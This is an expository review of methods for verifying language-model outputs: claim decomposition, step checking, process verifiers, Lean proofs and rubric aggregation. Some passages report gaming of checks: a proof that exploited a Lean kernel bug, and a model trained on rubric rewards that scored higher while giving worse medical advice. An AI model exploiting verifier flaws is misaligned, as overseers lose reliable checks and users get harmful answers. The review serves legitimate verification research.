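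Llama answered all these questions from memory. It got about 70% of the individual questions about listed names right, although only 17% of the names in its drafts were correct. The model evidently contained information that it didn't use when writing a list. But hiding the draft can't supply information that the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. In the biography test, Perplexity's search-based system was still more accurate on the rarest facts.

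### Giving the verifier one claim and its evidence

Apodex 1.1, an agent system that can look things up, restricts what its verifiers see. According to its developer, Apodex (2026), this is because a verifier that reads the solver's whole record tends to adopt the solver's assumptions, and one that solves the whole problem again can make new mistakes, which the lead agent then has to sort out.

An Apodex verifier receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim must meet. It may look for counterexamples, consult a different kind of source, check details such as names and formulas, or test whether the work follows the specification. If it finds a fault, it reports the disputed claim, the evidence against it and the repair needed. The lead agent can then reopen only that part of the task.

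Apodex doesn't report separately how much this verifier adds. On the developer's own benchmark of 41 search tasks, a team of agents scored 69.1 and a single agent scored 57.0, but the team also divided up the work and used more compute. Version 1.1 scored 0.8 points higher than version 1.0 for final verification, on a scale from 0 to 2. But the model, its training and the surrounding software all changed between versions, and Apodex notes that the comparison doesn't isolate any one component.

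Giving the verifier evidence that the solver chose is risky. In the publication example, the profile page supports the claim that the 1998 paper came first, so a verifier that reads only that page will accept the claim. The verifier needs to be able to look for other evidence, as Apodex's can.

Marco DeepResearch, another research agent from 2026, checks the results of sub-tasks separately from the final answer. This could catch a wrong intermediate result before later steps use it.

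### Splitting a claim when the evidence stays the same

Tests of whether splitting a claim improves fact-checking have had conflicting results. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) found almost no effect for GPT-4 on datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a sentence. In one example, a sentence reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the source disagrees only about labour. Splitting the sentence into four facts isolates the false one, that experts disagree about the weather.

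GPT-4 checked the facts separately and accepted a sentence only if every fact passed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of wrong claims caught and right claims accepted, was 75.6%, compared with 75.3% when it checked whole sentences. Checking the test set cost $212 instead of $107, and Tang and colleagues put the increase at two to four times, depending on the dataset. Among seven smaller checkers, splitting sentences into facts changed balanced accuracy by −3.3 to +1.2 points.

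Each sentence typically contained two to four facts, and GPT-4 could apparently handle that many at once. The verifier also received the same document whether or not the sentence was split. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary to find the evidence.

### Splitting a claim and searching for each part

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran a separate search for each sub-claim. Their system retrieved three Wikipedia articles or ten Google results, scored how well they supported the sub-claim, and combined the scores into a verdict. They compared this with one search and one check for the whole text. For one of their three splitting methods, the published figures imply these rates:

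| Text | Verifier | Catch rate, whole → split | False rejection rate, whole → split | Balanced accuracy, whole → split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 63% → 67% | 53% → 55% | 54.8% → 56.3% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 87% → 88% | 27% → 34% | 80.0% → 76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 75% → 39% | 62% → 21% | 56.8% → 58.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 68% | 21% → 39% | 65.3% → 64.4% |

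Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weaker verifiers and hurt stronger ones. In the table, the weaker verifier improved on each kind of text and the stronger one got worse. But most of the differences are small, and another splitting method raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers to 67.3%.

Splitting often changed how strict a verifier was more than how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck caught about half as many wrong answers after the split but accepted about twice as many right ones. Its F1 for accepting right answers rose from 48% to 68%, but its balanced accuracy rose by only 2 points.

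MiniCheck probably became more lenient because it scored a text by its best match with any one retrieved source, and few web pages support everything in a long answer. AlignScore scored texts the same way. When it checked whole answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which averaged 352 tokens, it accepted only about one right answer in 200. After splitting, it accepted 24% to 43% of the right answers, depending on the method. It also accepted many more wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy stayed below 55%.

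Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. Let A(whole) and A(part) be the verifier's accuracy on a whole claim and on a typical part of it. Let e be the chance that a search error spoils the whole-claim check, and E the chance that a search or splitting error spoils the divided one. The gain from splitting is then

A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak verifier judges 60% of whole claims and 80% of parts correctly, decomposition raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong verifier judges 85% of whole claims and 90% of parts correctly, decomposition lowers its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.5%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure e or E, so the formula explains why decomposition can help or hurt but doesn't predict which will happen in a particular system.

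They also varied the length of the text and the number of parts. For single sentences from Bing Chat, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

Some of the losses came from bad splits. One model had to split the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It wrote sub-claims saying that the two men did *not* found these institutions. A verifier that checks those sub-claims will find them true and accept the original false claim.

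GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% with FActScore's splitting method to 67.0% after GPT-4o reviewed and corrected the splits. This was slightly above the 65.3% for whole answers. GPT-4o could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so part of the gain may come from splitting less.

A split can also lose details. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, had four language models split sentences and measured the share of names, dates and figures that were kept. It was at least 99% for Wikipedia sentences and ranged from 82% to 95% for news text. This measure also penalises some harmless rewording, but losing a single date or name can reverse the result of a fact-check.

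Numerical claims may be especially likely to lose meaning when split. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting them made fact-checking worse. For example, splitting "exports grew faster than imports" into "exports grew" and "imports grew" drops the comparison.

### Giving each part its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested separately how much it helps to match evidence to each sub-claim and to know whether each sub-claim is true. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label.

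One claim, for instance, was that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France while flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The full evidence runs to several paragraphs, much of it repetitive. To check the number of people, a verifier needs only the sentence that mentions "144 passengers and six crew", which makes 150, not 148.

The language model Qwen3-14B judged whether each whole claim was true or false. Akhter and colleagues left out the claims that were still unresolved, which leaves about 274. They varied what the model saw. F1 here is the average of the values for true and false claims:

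| What the model saw | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided claim, all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| All the evidence under every sub-claim, human labels | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| All the evidence under every sub-claim, no labels | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Own evidence for each sub-claim, human labels | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Own evidence for each sub-claim, no labels | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Own evidence for each sub-claim, labels predicted by Qwen | 0.596 | 0.643 |
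| All the evidence under every sub-claim, labels predicted by Qwen | 0.434 | 0.441 |

The clearest gain came from giving each sub-claim its own evidence and a human label. The gain in F1 was small enough to be due to chance when the sub-claims had human labels but all the evidence was repeated under each one.

Without labels, giving each sub-claim its own evidence slightly lowered F1 but slightly raised balanced accuracy, so it isn't clearly better or worse than leaving the claim whole. In these runs, the model received all the sub-claims in one prompt and gave one verdict on the whole claim. The prompt listed the sub-claims with their evidence but didn't require the model to check each one separately.

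The model was given human labels answering every sub-question, yet F1 reached only 0.627. One reason is that the truth of a claim's parts doesn't determine the truth of the whole claim in this dataset. The Germanwings claim counts as true even though it gives the wrong number of people, because the rest was right and the number was a minor error in an early report. The model was also instructed not to trust the labels blindly.

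The result with predicted labels is closer to what a working system could achieve, but people had still chosen the evidence for each sub-claim. It also seems to come from a much smaller test set. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 78 claims, only 55 of them known to be true or false. The gap between 0.596 and the undivided claim's 0.564 could easily come from chance or from the different selection of claims.

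Repeating all the evidence clearly lowered F1 on MMM-Fact, a dataset with six to ten sources per claim, from 0.755 to 0.688 across 1,181 complex claims. On 163 claims about COVID-19, each with one source, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. Neither test included labels. Repetition makes the prompt much longer, and Akhter and colleagues cut off anything beyond about 41,000 tokens, so excess length may explain some of the harm.

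### Why the studies disagree

Splitting helps most when it gives the verifier better evidence or makes it answer a question it would otherwise skip. In the *MiniCheck* study, GPT-4 already had the right document and only a few facts to compare with it, so splitting helped little. Splitting was more useful for long chatbot answers, because no single page covered everything in them and each part could match a different source. In the Twitter study, repeating the same evidence added no information, but the human labels supplied answers the model hadn't worked out itself.

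Splitting does harm when the answers to the sub-questions are unreliable. The Twitter claims have about three sub-claims each. When Qwen labelled a settled sub-claim true or false, it was right 65% of the time. If errors are independent, all three labels will be right only 27% of the time, compared with 86% if each label were 95% accurate.

The studies also differ in how much evidence they give the verifier. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, the verifier could use 50 search results for an answer split into five parts, but only ten for the undivided answer. Some of the effect of splitting may therefore come from the additional searching. A fairer test would give the whole-answer verifier the same 50 results.

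A capable verifier can usually check a whole claim at once if one short source covers it, with less work than checking each part. When the parts depend on different sources, it makes more sense to search for each part separately and show the verifier only the relevant passages.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a sub-question. The human annotators in the Twitter study labelled 34% of the sub-claims unverified, because they found either no evidence or evidence on both sides. A verifier that can only answer true or false has to guess in these cases. Suppose a right answer has three sub-claims, the evidence confirms two, and the verifier guesses on the third. If every sub-claim has to pass, the verifier will reject the answer half the time, and readers won't know that the verdict rests on a guess.

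"Cannot tell" also calls for a different next step from "false". If the scientist's publication list is behind a login, the verifier should try a library catalogue or ask someone with access. If it has to answer yes or no, it may report that there is no earlier paper and stop searching. "Cannot tell" doesn't have to count as a pass, and *FineVerify*'s results suggest that it shouldn't.

Akhter and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake, though it is plausible. They compared Qwen's labels with those of a smaller model trained on the dataset. The smaller model answered "unverified" 35% of the time, and Qwen did so 16% of the time. With the smaller model's labels, F1 on whole claims was slightly lower (0.584, versus 0.596 with Qwen's) and varied much more between runs.

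The smaller model's caution was also poorly targeted. When it labeled a settled sub-claim true or false, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen. A verifier that abstains on the questions it is least sure about should be more accurate on the rest. The smaller model also identified only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen. But Qwen called sub-claims false too often, and only 28% of those it called false really were.

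Training can make a verifier better at noticing missing evidence. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and then write documents that left out one sentence of each pair. A small model trained partly on such documents reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The model has only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so it can't distinguish a claim the source contradicts from one it never mentions.

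## Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

A verifier can check where a politician was born without reading the rest of the answer. The steps of an argument are different, because each one builds on earlier ones. Here is a calculation of how many pencils each table in a school has:

1. The school buys 15 boxes of 12 pencils, so it has 15 × 12 = 180.
2. The office keeps 40, which leaves 180 − 40 = 140.
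3. Seven classes share these equally, so each class gets 140 ÷ 7 = 25.
4. Each class has five tables, so each table gets 25 ÷ 5 = 5.
5. Each table already had 3 pencils, so it now has 5 + 3 = 8.

Step 3 is wrong, because 140 ÷ 7 is 20. Steps 4 and 5 also reach false conclusions, since each table gets 4 pencils and ends up with 7. But both inferences are valid, because if each class did have 25 pencils, each table would get 5 and end up with 8.

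A verifier that checks whether each conclusion is true will reject three steps, while one that checks whether each step follows from its premises (the statements it relies on) will reject only step 3, the one that needs repair. The second check is also narrower, because the verifier can confirm that 25 ÷ 5 = 5 without knowing about the boxes. If the starting facts are true and every step follows from its premises, the final conclusion must be true.

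Faulty reasoning can reach a right answer, so checking the final answer is no substitute for checking the steps. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to work out how much more likely it is to roll more than 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. It counted two numbers above 3 instead of three, and three pairs of even numbers instead of nine. The mistakes cancelled out, so its calculation of 1/3 − 1/12 gave the same 25% as the correct 1/2 − 1/4.

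Solutions to hard problems often contain a faulty step even when the final answer is correct. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for errors in solutions by twelve open-weight models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set of olympiad-level problems.

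### Learning from steps or from final answers

Early research on step-by-step checking was mostly about how to train verifiers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one verifier on whether solutions reached the right answer, and another on human judgments of where each solution first went wrong. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, and a verifier's scores determined which one to return.

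| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two verifiers did about equally well. People checked the reasoning in 200 solutions per method, so the gap in the last column amounts to about two solutions. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they made the second verifier by training the first one further, which means it learned from both answers and steps.

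Uesato and colleagues also found that the scores of the verifier trained on final answers matched the human step labels more closely than the answer labels used in its training. Recognising sound steps may have been the easiest way to predict right answers, although they warn that this could be specific to the dataset.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer result with GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. A verifier trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared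 with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. They used their large step-trained verifier instead of people to label the solutions, and training on step labels still produced the better verifier. Step labels identify the faulty step, which a verifier otherwise has to learn to locate from a label that marks the whole solution wrong. Lightman and colleagues suggest that the 2022 result differed because that study used so few step labels.

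In both studies, the verifier read the whole solution regardless of which labels it had learned from. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of training on step labels than about the value of checking each step separately.

More recent work suggests that a verifier can learn to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution in writing and then give a verdict on it. The model is rewarded only when the verdict is right, but its judgments of individual steps also improve, because reasoning that judges the steps correctly is more likely to end in the right verdict.

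This avoids labelling each step, but the training still needs reliable labels for whole solutions. A matching final answer is a poor label on problems where half of the right answers rest on faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to match. As Lightman and colleagues point out, deciding whether such a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake, so the labeller has to check the steps anyway.

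### Showing the verifier only the premises it needs

Ling and colleagues tested separate checks directly, using ChatGPT as both solver and verifier. The solver numbered the facts in the question and listed the numbers of the facts and earlier steps that each new step relied on. The verifier could then see one step and its listed premises, without the rest of the solution. For each of six kinds of task, they tested about 50 sound and 50 faulty pieces of reasoning:

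| What the verifier saw | Sound reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, all available premises, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, needed premises only, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| One step, needed premises only, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |

When ChatGPT judged whole solutions, it accepted nearly all of them. It caught many more errors when it checked each step separately, and removing irrelevant premises raised its average accuracy from 57% to 69%. But without a worked example of how to check a step, checking steps separately was barely better than judging whole solutions. The whole solutions were also in a different format from those checked step by step, which may explain part of the gap. Current models are much better at finding errors and may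 gain less from separate checks.

On one task, joining the last letters of several words, the verifier caught 6% of the errors with or without the method. Ling and colleagues suggest the method made no difference because each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so none can be removed.

A check that relies on the solver's list of premises can reject correct steps. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but listed only the second fact as a premise, so the step failed its check. When Ling and colleagues discarded solutions that failed, final-answer accuracy fell slightly, partly because some of the discarded solutions had right answers.

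A verifier given so little information can also miss a misreading of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and then receives more pennies, and the task is to find how many pennies she has. ChatGPT took "pennies" to mean cents and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The later steps followed from that misreading, and the verifier didn't detect it.

Some checks don't need a language model. *VeryTrace* (2026) rewrites a solution in a machine-readable format that gives each step a type and a list of premises. A program then recalculates the arithmetic, so it would find the error in step 3 of the pencil problem every time. A step may cite only given facts, assumptions and earlier claims. This rules out some circular arguments, in which every step looks valid but the reasoning relies on its own conclusion.

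### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* tests whether a verifier can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or determine that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the first error because experts can disagree about whether later steps are correct. For example, someone could reasonably call step 4 of the pencil calculation either right or wrong.

The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and at least three experts had to agree on each. Even experts with doctoral-level training hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

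The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the exact first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when given only instructions. Five existing verifiers trained to rate steps scored 27 to 42. Developers had often trained such verifiers on automatic labels, which measure how frequently a solver reaches the right answer from a given step and so can reward bad steps that happen to lead to right answers. A verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5.

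*Hard2Verify* is a harder successor. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps of its 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 on *ProcessBench* to 2.5, because weaker verifiers accepted almost every step. The scores below use the same formula as *ProcessBench*, except that the middle column asks only for the right verdict on the solution:

| Verifier | Right verdict | Exact first error |
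|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Newer models probably do better, but the gap between the columns illustrates how a verifier can correctly reject a proof while blaming the wrong step. This mistake does no harm if the verifier only has to accept or reject the proof, but it will mislead a solver that tries to repair it. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since the models marked every step for the first column and named a single step for the second.

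*Hard2Verify* counts any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so it would mark steps 3, 4 and 5 of the pencil calculation as errors. A verifier given only the premises of each step would pass steps 4 and 5, and the benchmark would score both as mistakes. The verifier's verdict on the whole calculation would still be right.

### Reading the whole proof

A verifier that judges each step separately also needs to work out how a mistake affects the rest of the argument. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that models often notice that an early step is wrong but still give credit for a later step that depends on it.

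In the same paper, smaller models graded proofs more accurately without a marking scheme. With one, they tended to assume that a proof had earned the listed points. For example, one scheme gave credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle, and a grader without the scheme found that the proof had never established this. Larger models didn't have this problem, and used the scheme to help distribute the marks.

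Looking for the first error can also be too strict. Models sometimes try one approach, abandon it and start again. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that gave such proofs scores close to zero because of the abandoned attempt, while human graders graded only the final argument. Listing the premises of each step would help, because a checker could then ignore mistakes that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

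Other evidence favours more structured checking. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading when a model works in several stages and has reference solutions. Its simpler method already included an instruction to go through the proof step by step, so "whole-proof" grading can include some decomposition. The reference solutions may account for much of the gain. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a grader without reference material overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. Most of the largest disagreements involved polished proofs with basic logical errors.

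*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an agent that treats every step as unproved until the agent can justify it. If the agent finds a flaw, it checks again before rejecting the step, which reduces false rejections. It failed to verify only three of the valid proofs. But it accepted some flawed proofs because they presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous style. A step that follows from a false theorem has the same defect as step 4 of the pencil calculation, and a verifier can catch it only by checking the theorem.

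Data on research-level proofs is scarce because experts need so long to check them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from detailed referee reports on AI-written proofs. The test has 16 proofs with 24 known errors, but only three of the proofs are correct, which is far too few to measure how often a verifier rejects a correct proof.

### Proofs that a program can check

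Formal proof is the most thorough form of step-by-step checking. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the most popular such system among mathematicians. A small program called the kernel checks every inference. If it accepts the proof, nobody needs to prove the theorem again or know how the solver found the proof. Like the certificates in the definition of NP, the proof contains everything the verifier needs. Users can also export a proof and check it with independent software (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

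Writing a formal proof used to take experts a great deal of work, but Taylor says that any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can now formalise their own results. Checking a proof can still require a powerful computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes running out of memory while checking Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of code. The check worked on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

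A partly formal approach can help with ordinary proofs. *StepProof* (2025) translates each step into a formal language separately, so if the program verifies only three of six steps, the reader knows which three still need checking. A failed step isn't necessarily wrong, because the translation may be bad or the program may not have found a proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, some formalised and some not. Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error that, like the wrong step in the pencil calculation, undermined everything built on it. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

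None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had been formalised, according to Xena. Lean's kernel would normally have rejected a proof containing the faulty argument. But the case is weak evidence that the formalised manuscripts are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not be in one of these.

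### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena illustrates this with an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempt uses Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

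That mistake would soon be noticed, because no proof of the false statement would pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof that shows nothing about Fermat's theorem.

The formal statement may also correctly express a different result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could think the proof of the conjecture had been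 checked.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It relied on a kernel bug that made it possible to "prove" any statement. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that an independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit it along with a separate bug in nanoda. By September, AI testing had found three more such problems and the developers had fixed them, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but the risk is greater when an AI system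 gets a reward for any proof that passes.

Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

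The post's author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in a definition could easily leave a group off the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But if a mistake weakened the theorem but left it true, the proof would still pass, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

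## Combining the results into one verdict

The wrong answer in the publication example passes three of its four checks. A verifier that requires every check to pass will reject it, while one that averages the results will score it 75% and may well accept it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to score an answer against a rubric. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results, usually as a weighted average. In implicit aggregation, a judge reads all the criteria and gives one score, so there is no formula to tune. DeepVerifier falls between the two, because its final judge reads the results of separate checks before choosing a score.

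### Requiring every check to pass

If an answer is right only when all its parts are right, the obvious rule is to reject it when any check fails. But false rejections then add up, as they did in the earlier example with ten statements. If each of m checks wrongly fails a true part at rate f, independently of the others, the false rejection rate is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

The table uses f = 5%. Its last column assumes that a wrong answer has one false part and that the check on that part rejects it 90% of the time.

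| Checks | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 91% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 30 | 79% | 98% |

With 30 checks, the rule rejects most answers, whether they are right or wrong. Keeping the false rejection rate at 5% would require each check to wrongly fail only about one true part in 600. The formula overstates the problem if errors tend to occur together, as when one misread page makes several checks fail on the same answer. If all the checks go wrong on the same answers, the false rejection rate stays at 5%.

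The verifier can also recheck any part that fails, and reject the answer only if that part fails again. With 30 checks, this would cut false rejections from 79% to 7% and lower the catch rate from 98% to 82%, if each recheck were independent of the first check. The same model rechecking the same page will often repeat its first mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Another option is to tolerate some failures. With ten checks, accepting an answer that fails at most one is the same as requiring an average of at least 90%. This cuts false rejections from 40% to 9%, but the catch rate for answers with one false part falls from 94% to 34%, because the check on that part usually fails and the rule allows one failure. If wrong answers have three false parts, the same rule still catches 98% of them. Averaging therefore works badly when a single error is enough to spoil an answer, unless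 wrong answers tend to contain several errors.

### Weights, and why equal weights aren't equal

A weighted average can make important checks count for more. If the check for earlier papers has a weight of 5 and the other three have a weight of 1, the wrong answer in the publication example scores 3 out of 8, or 38%, instead of 75%.

Fine-tuning the weights may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Neither a different weighting nor a hierarchical grouping consistently improved accuracy. With one judge, changing the weights raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points.

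How much a criterion affects the combined score also depends on how well the judge separates answers that meet it from answers that don't, not just on its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score a judge gives to answers that meet the criterion minus the average it gives to those that don't. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that meet criterion A and 5% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.9. For criterion B, which is vaguer, it passes 90% and 60%, for a gain of 0.3. With equal weights, meeting A raises an answer's expected score three times as much as meeting B.

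Dividing each criterion's score by its gain would even this out, but Fan and colleagues found that it made rankings worse. They used graded scores from the small model Mistral-7B to rank the answers in each group by how many criteria they met. Equalising the gains lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though the gains were calculated from the true labels. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. In the example, this would give more influence to B, the criterion the judge assesses worst. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

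### When easy points make up for a serious failure

Under any average, an answer can make up for failing an important check by passing easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this effect in an experiment that trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

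When the user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model answered with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in a long text. But cutting the answers by 42% didn't improve the score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the whole problem.

The flaw was visible in the reward before any training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points.

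Changing only the combination rule undid part of the damage. Grouping the same criteria, and giving a group credit only if all its criteria held, recovered about a third of the loss. Having a judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40%. The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses two to five groups and adds a failure clause to each, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies. The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary ones. Both scores are better than the weighted sum's, but the first is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did all of this scoring, including on the criteria that physicians wrote.

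A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can have the same problem without any training, as the publication example shows. The simplest remedy is to reject any answer that fails one of a few essential checks and to average the results of the other checks.

### What averaging gains and what it costs

Averages remain popular because they reduce noise. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, analyzes when averaging separate checks gives a better training signal than judging the whole response once. If the errors are independent, averaging m verdicts can reduce the variance by a factor of m. But averaging also gives credit to incomplete responses. A response that meets two of three requirements scores 67%, although it didn't do what the user asked.

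Their theorem compares both scores with an ideal one, which is 1 if a response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of good responses that the whole-response judgment accepts, and q the share of bad ones it rejects. Let p′ and q′ be the corresponding rates for single requirements. If errors on different requirements are independent, the average has a mean squared error no larger than that of the whole-response judgment in these cases:

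- For a good response, if p′ ≥ p. The verifier must recognise a met requirement at least as often as it recognises a good response.
- For a bad response, if (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)s)² + 1/(4m) ≤ 1 − q, where s is the share of requirements that the response meets.

The expression inside the large brackets is the bad response's expected average score. Its square measures the undeserved credit, and 1/(4m) is an allowance for noise, which shrinks as the number of checks, m, grows. Their sum must not exceed the share of bad responses that the whole-response judgment accepts.

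Dash and colleagues measured these rates for two open-weight OpenAI models, using instructions that a program can also check, such as word limits and required phrases:

| Verifier | What it judged | Good ones rejected | Bad ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Whole response | 52.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Single requirement | 12.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole response | 44.8% | 70.9% |
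| GPT-OSS-120B | Single requirement | 14.0% | 71.2% |

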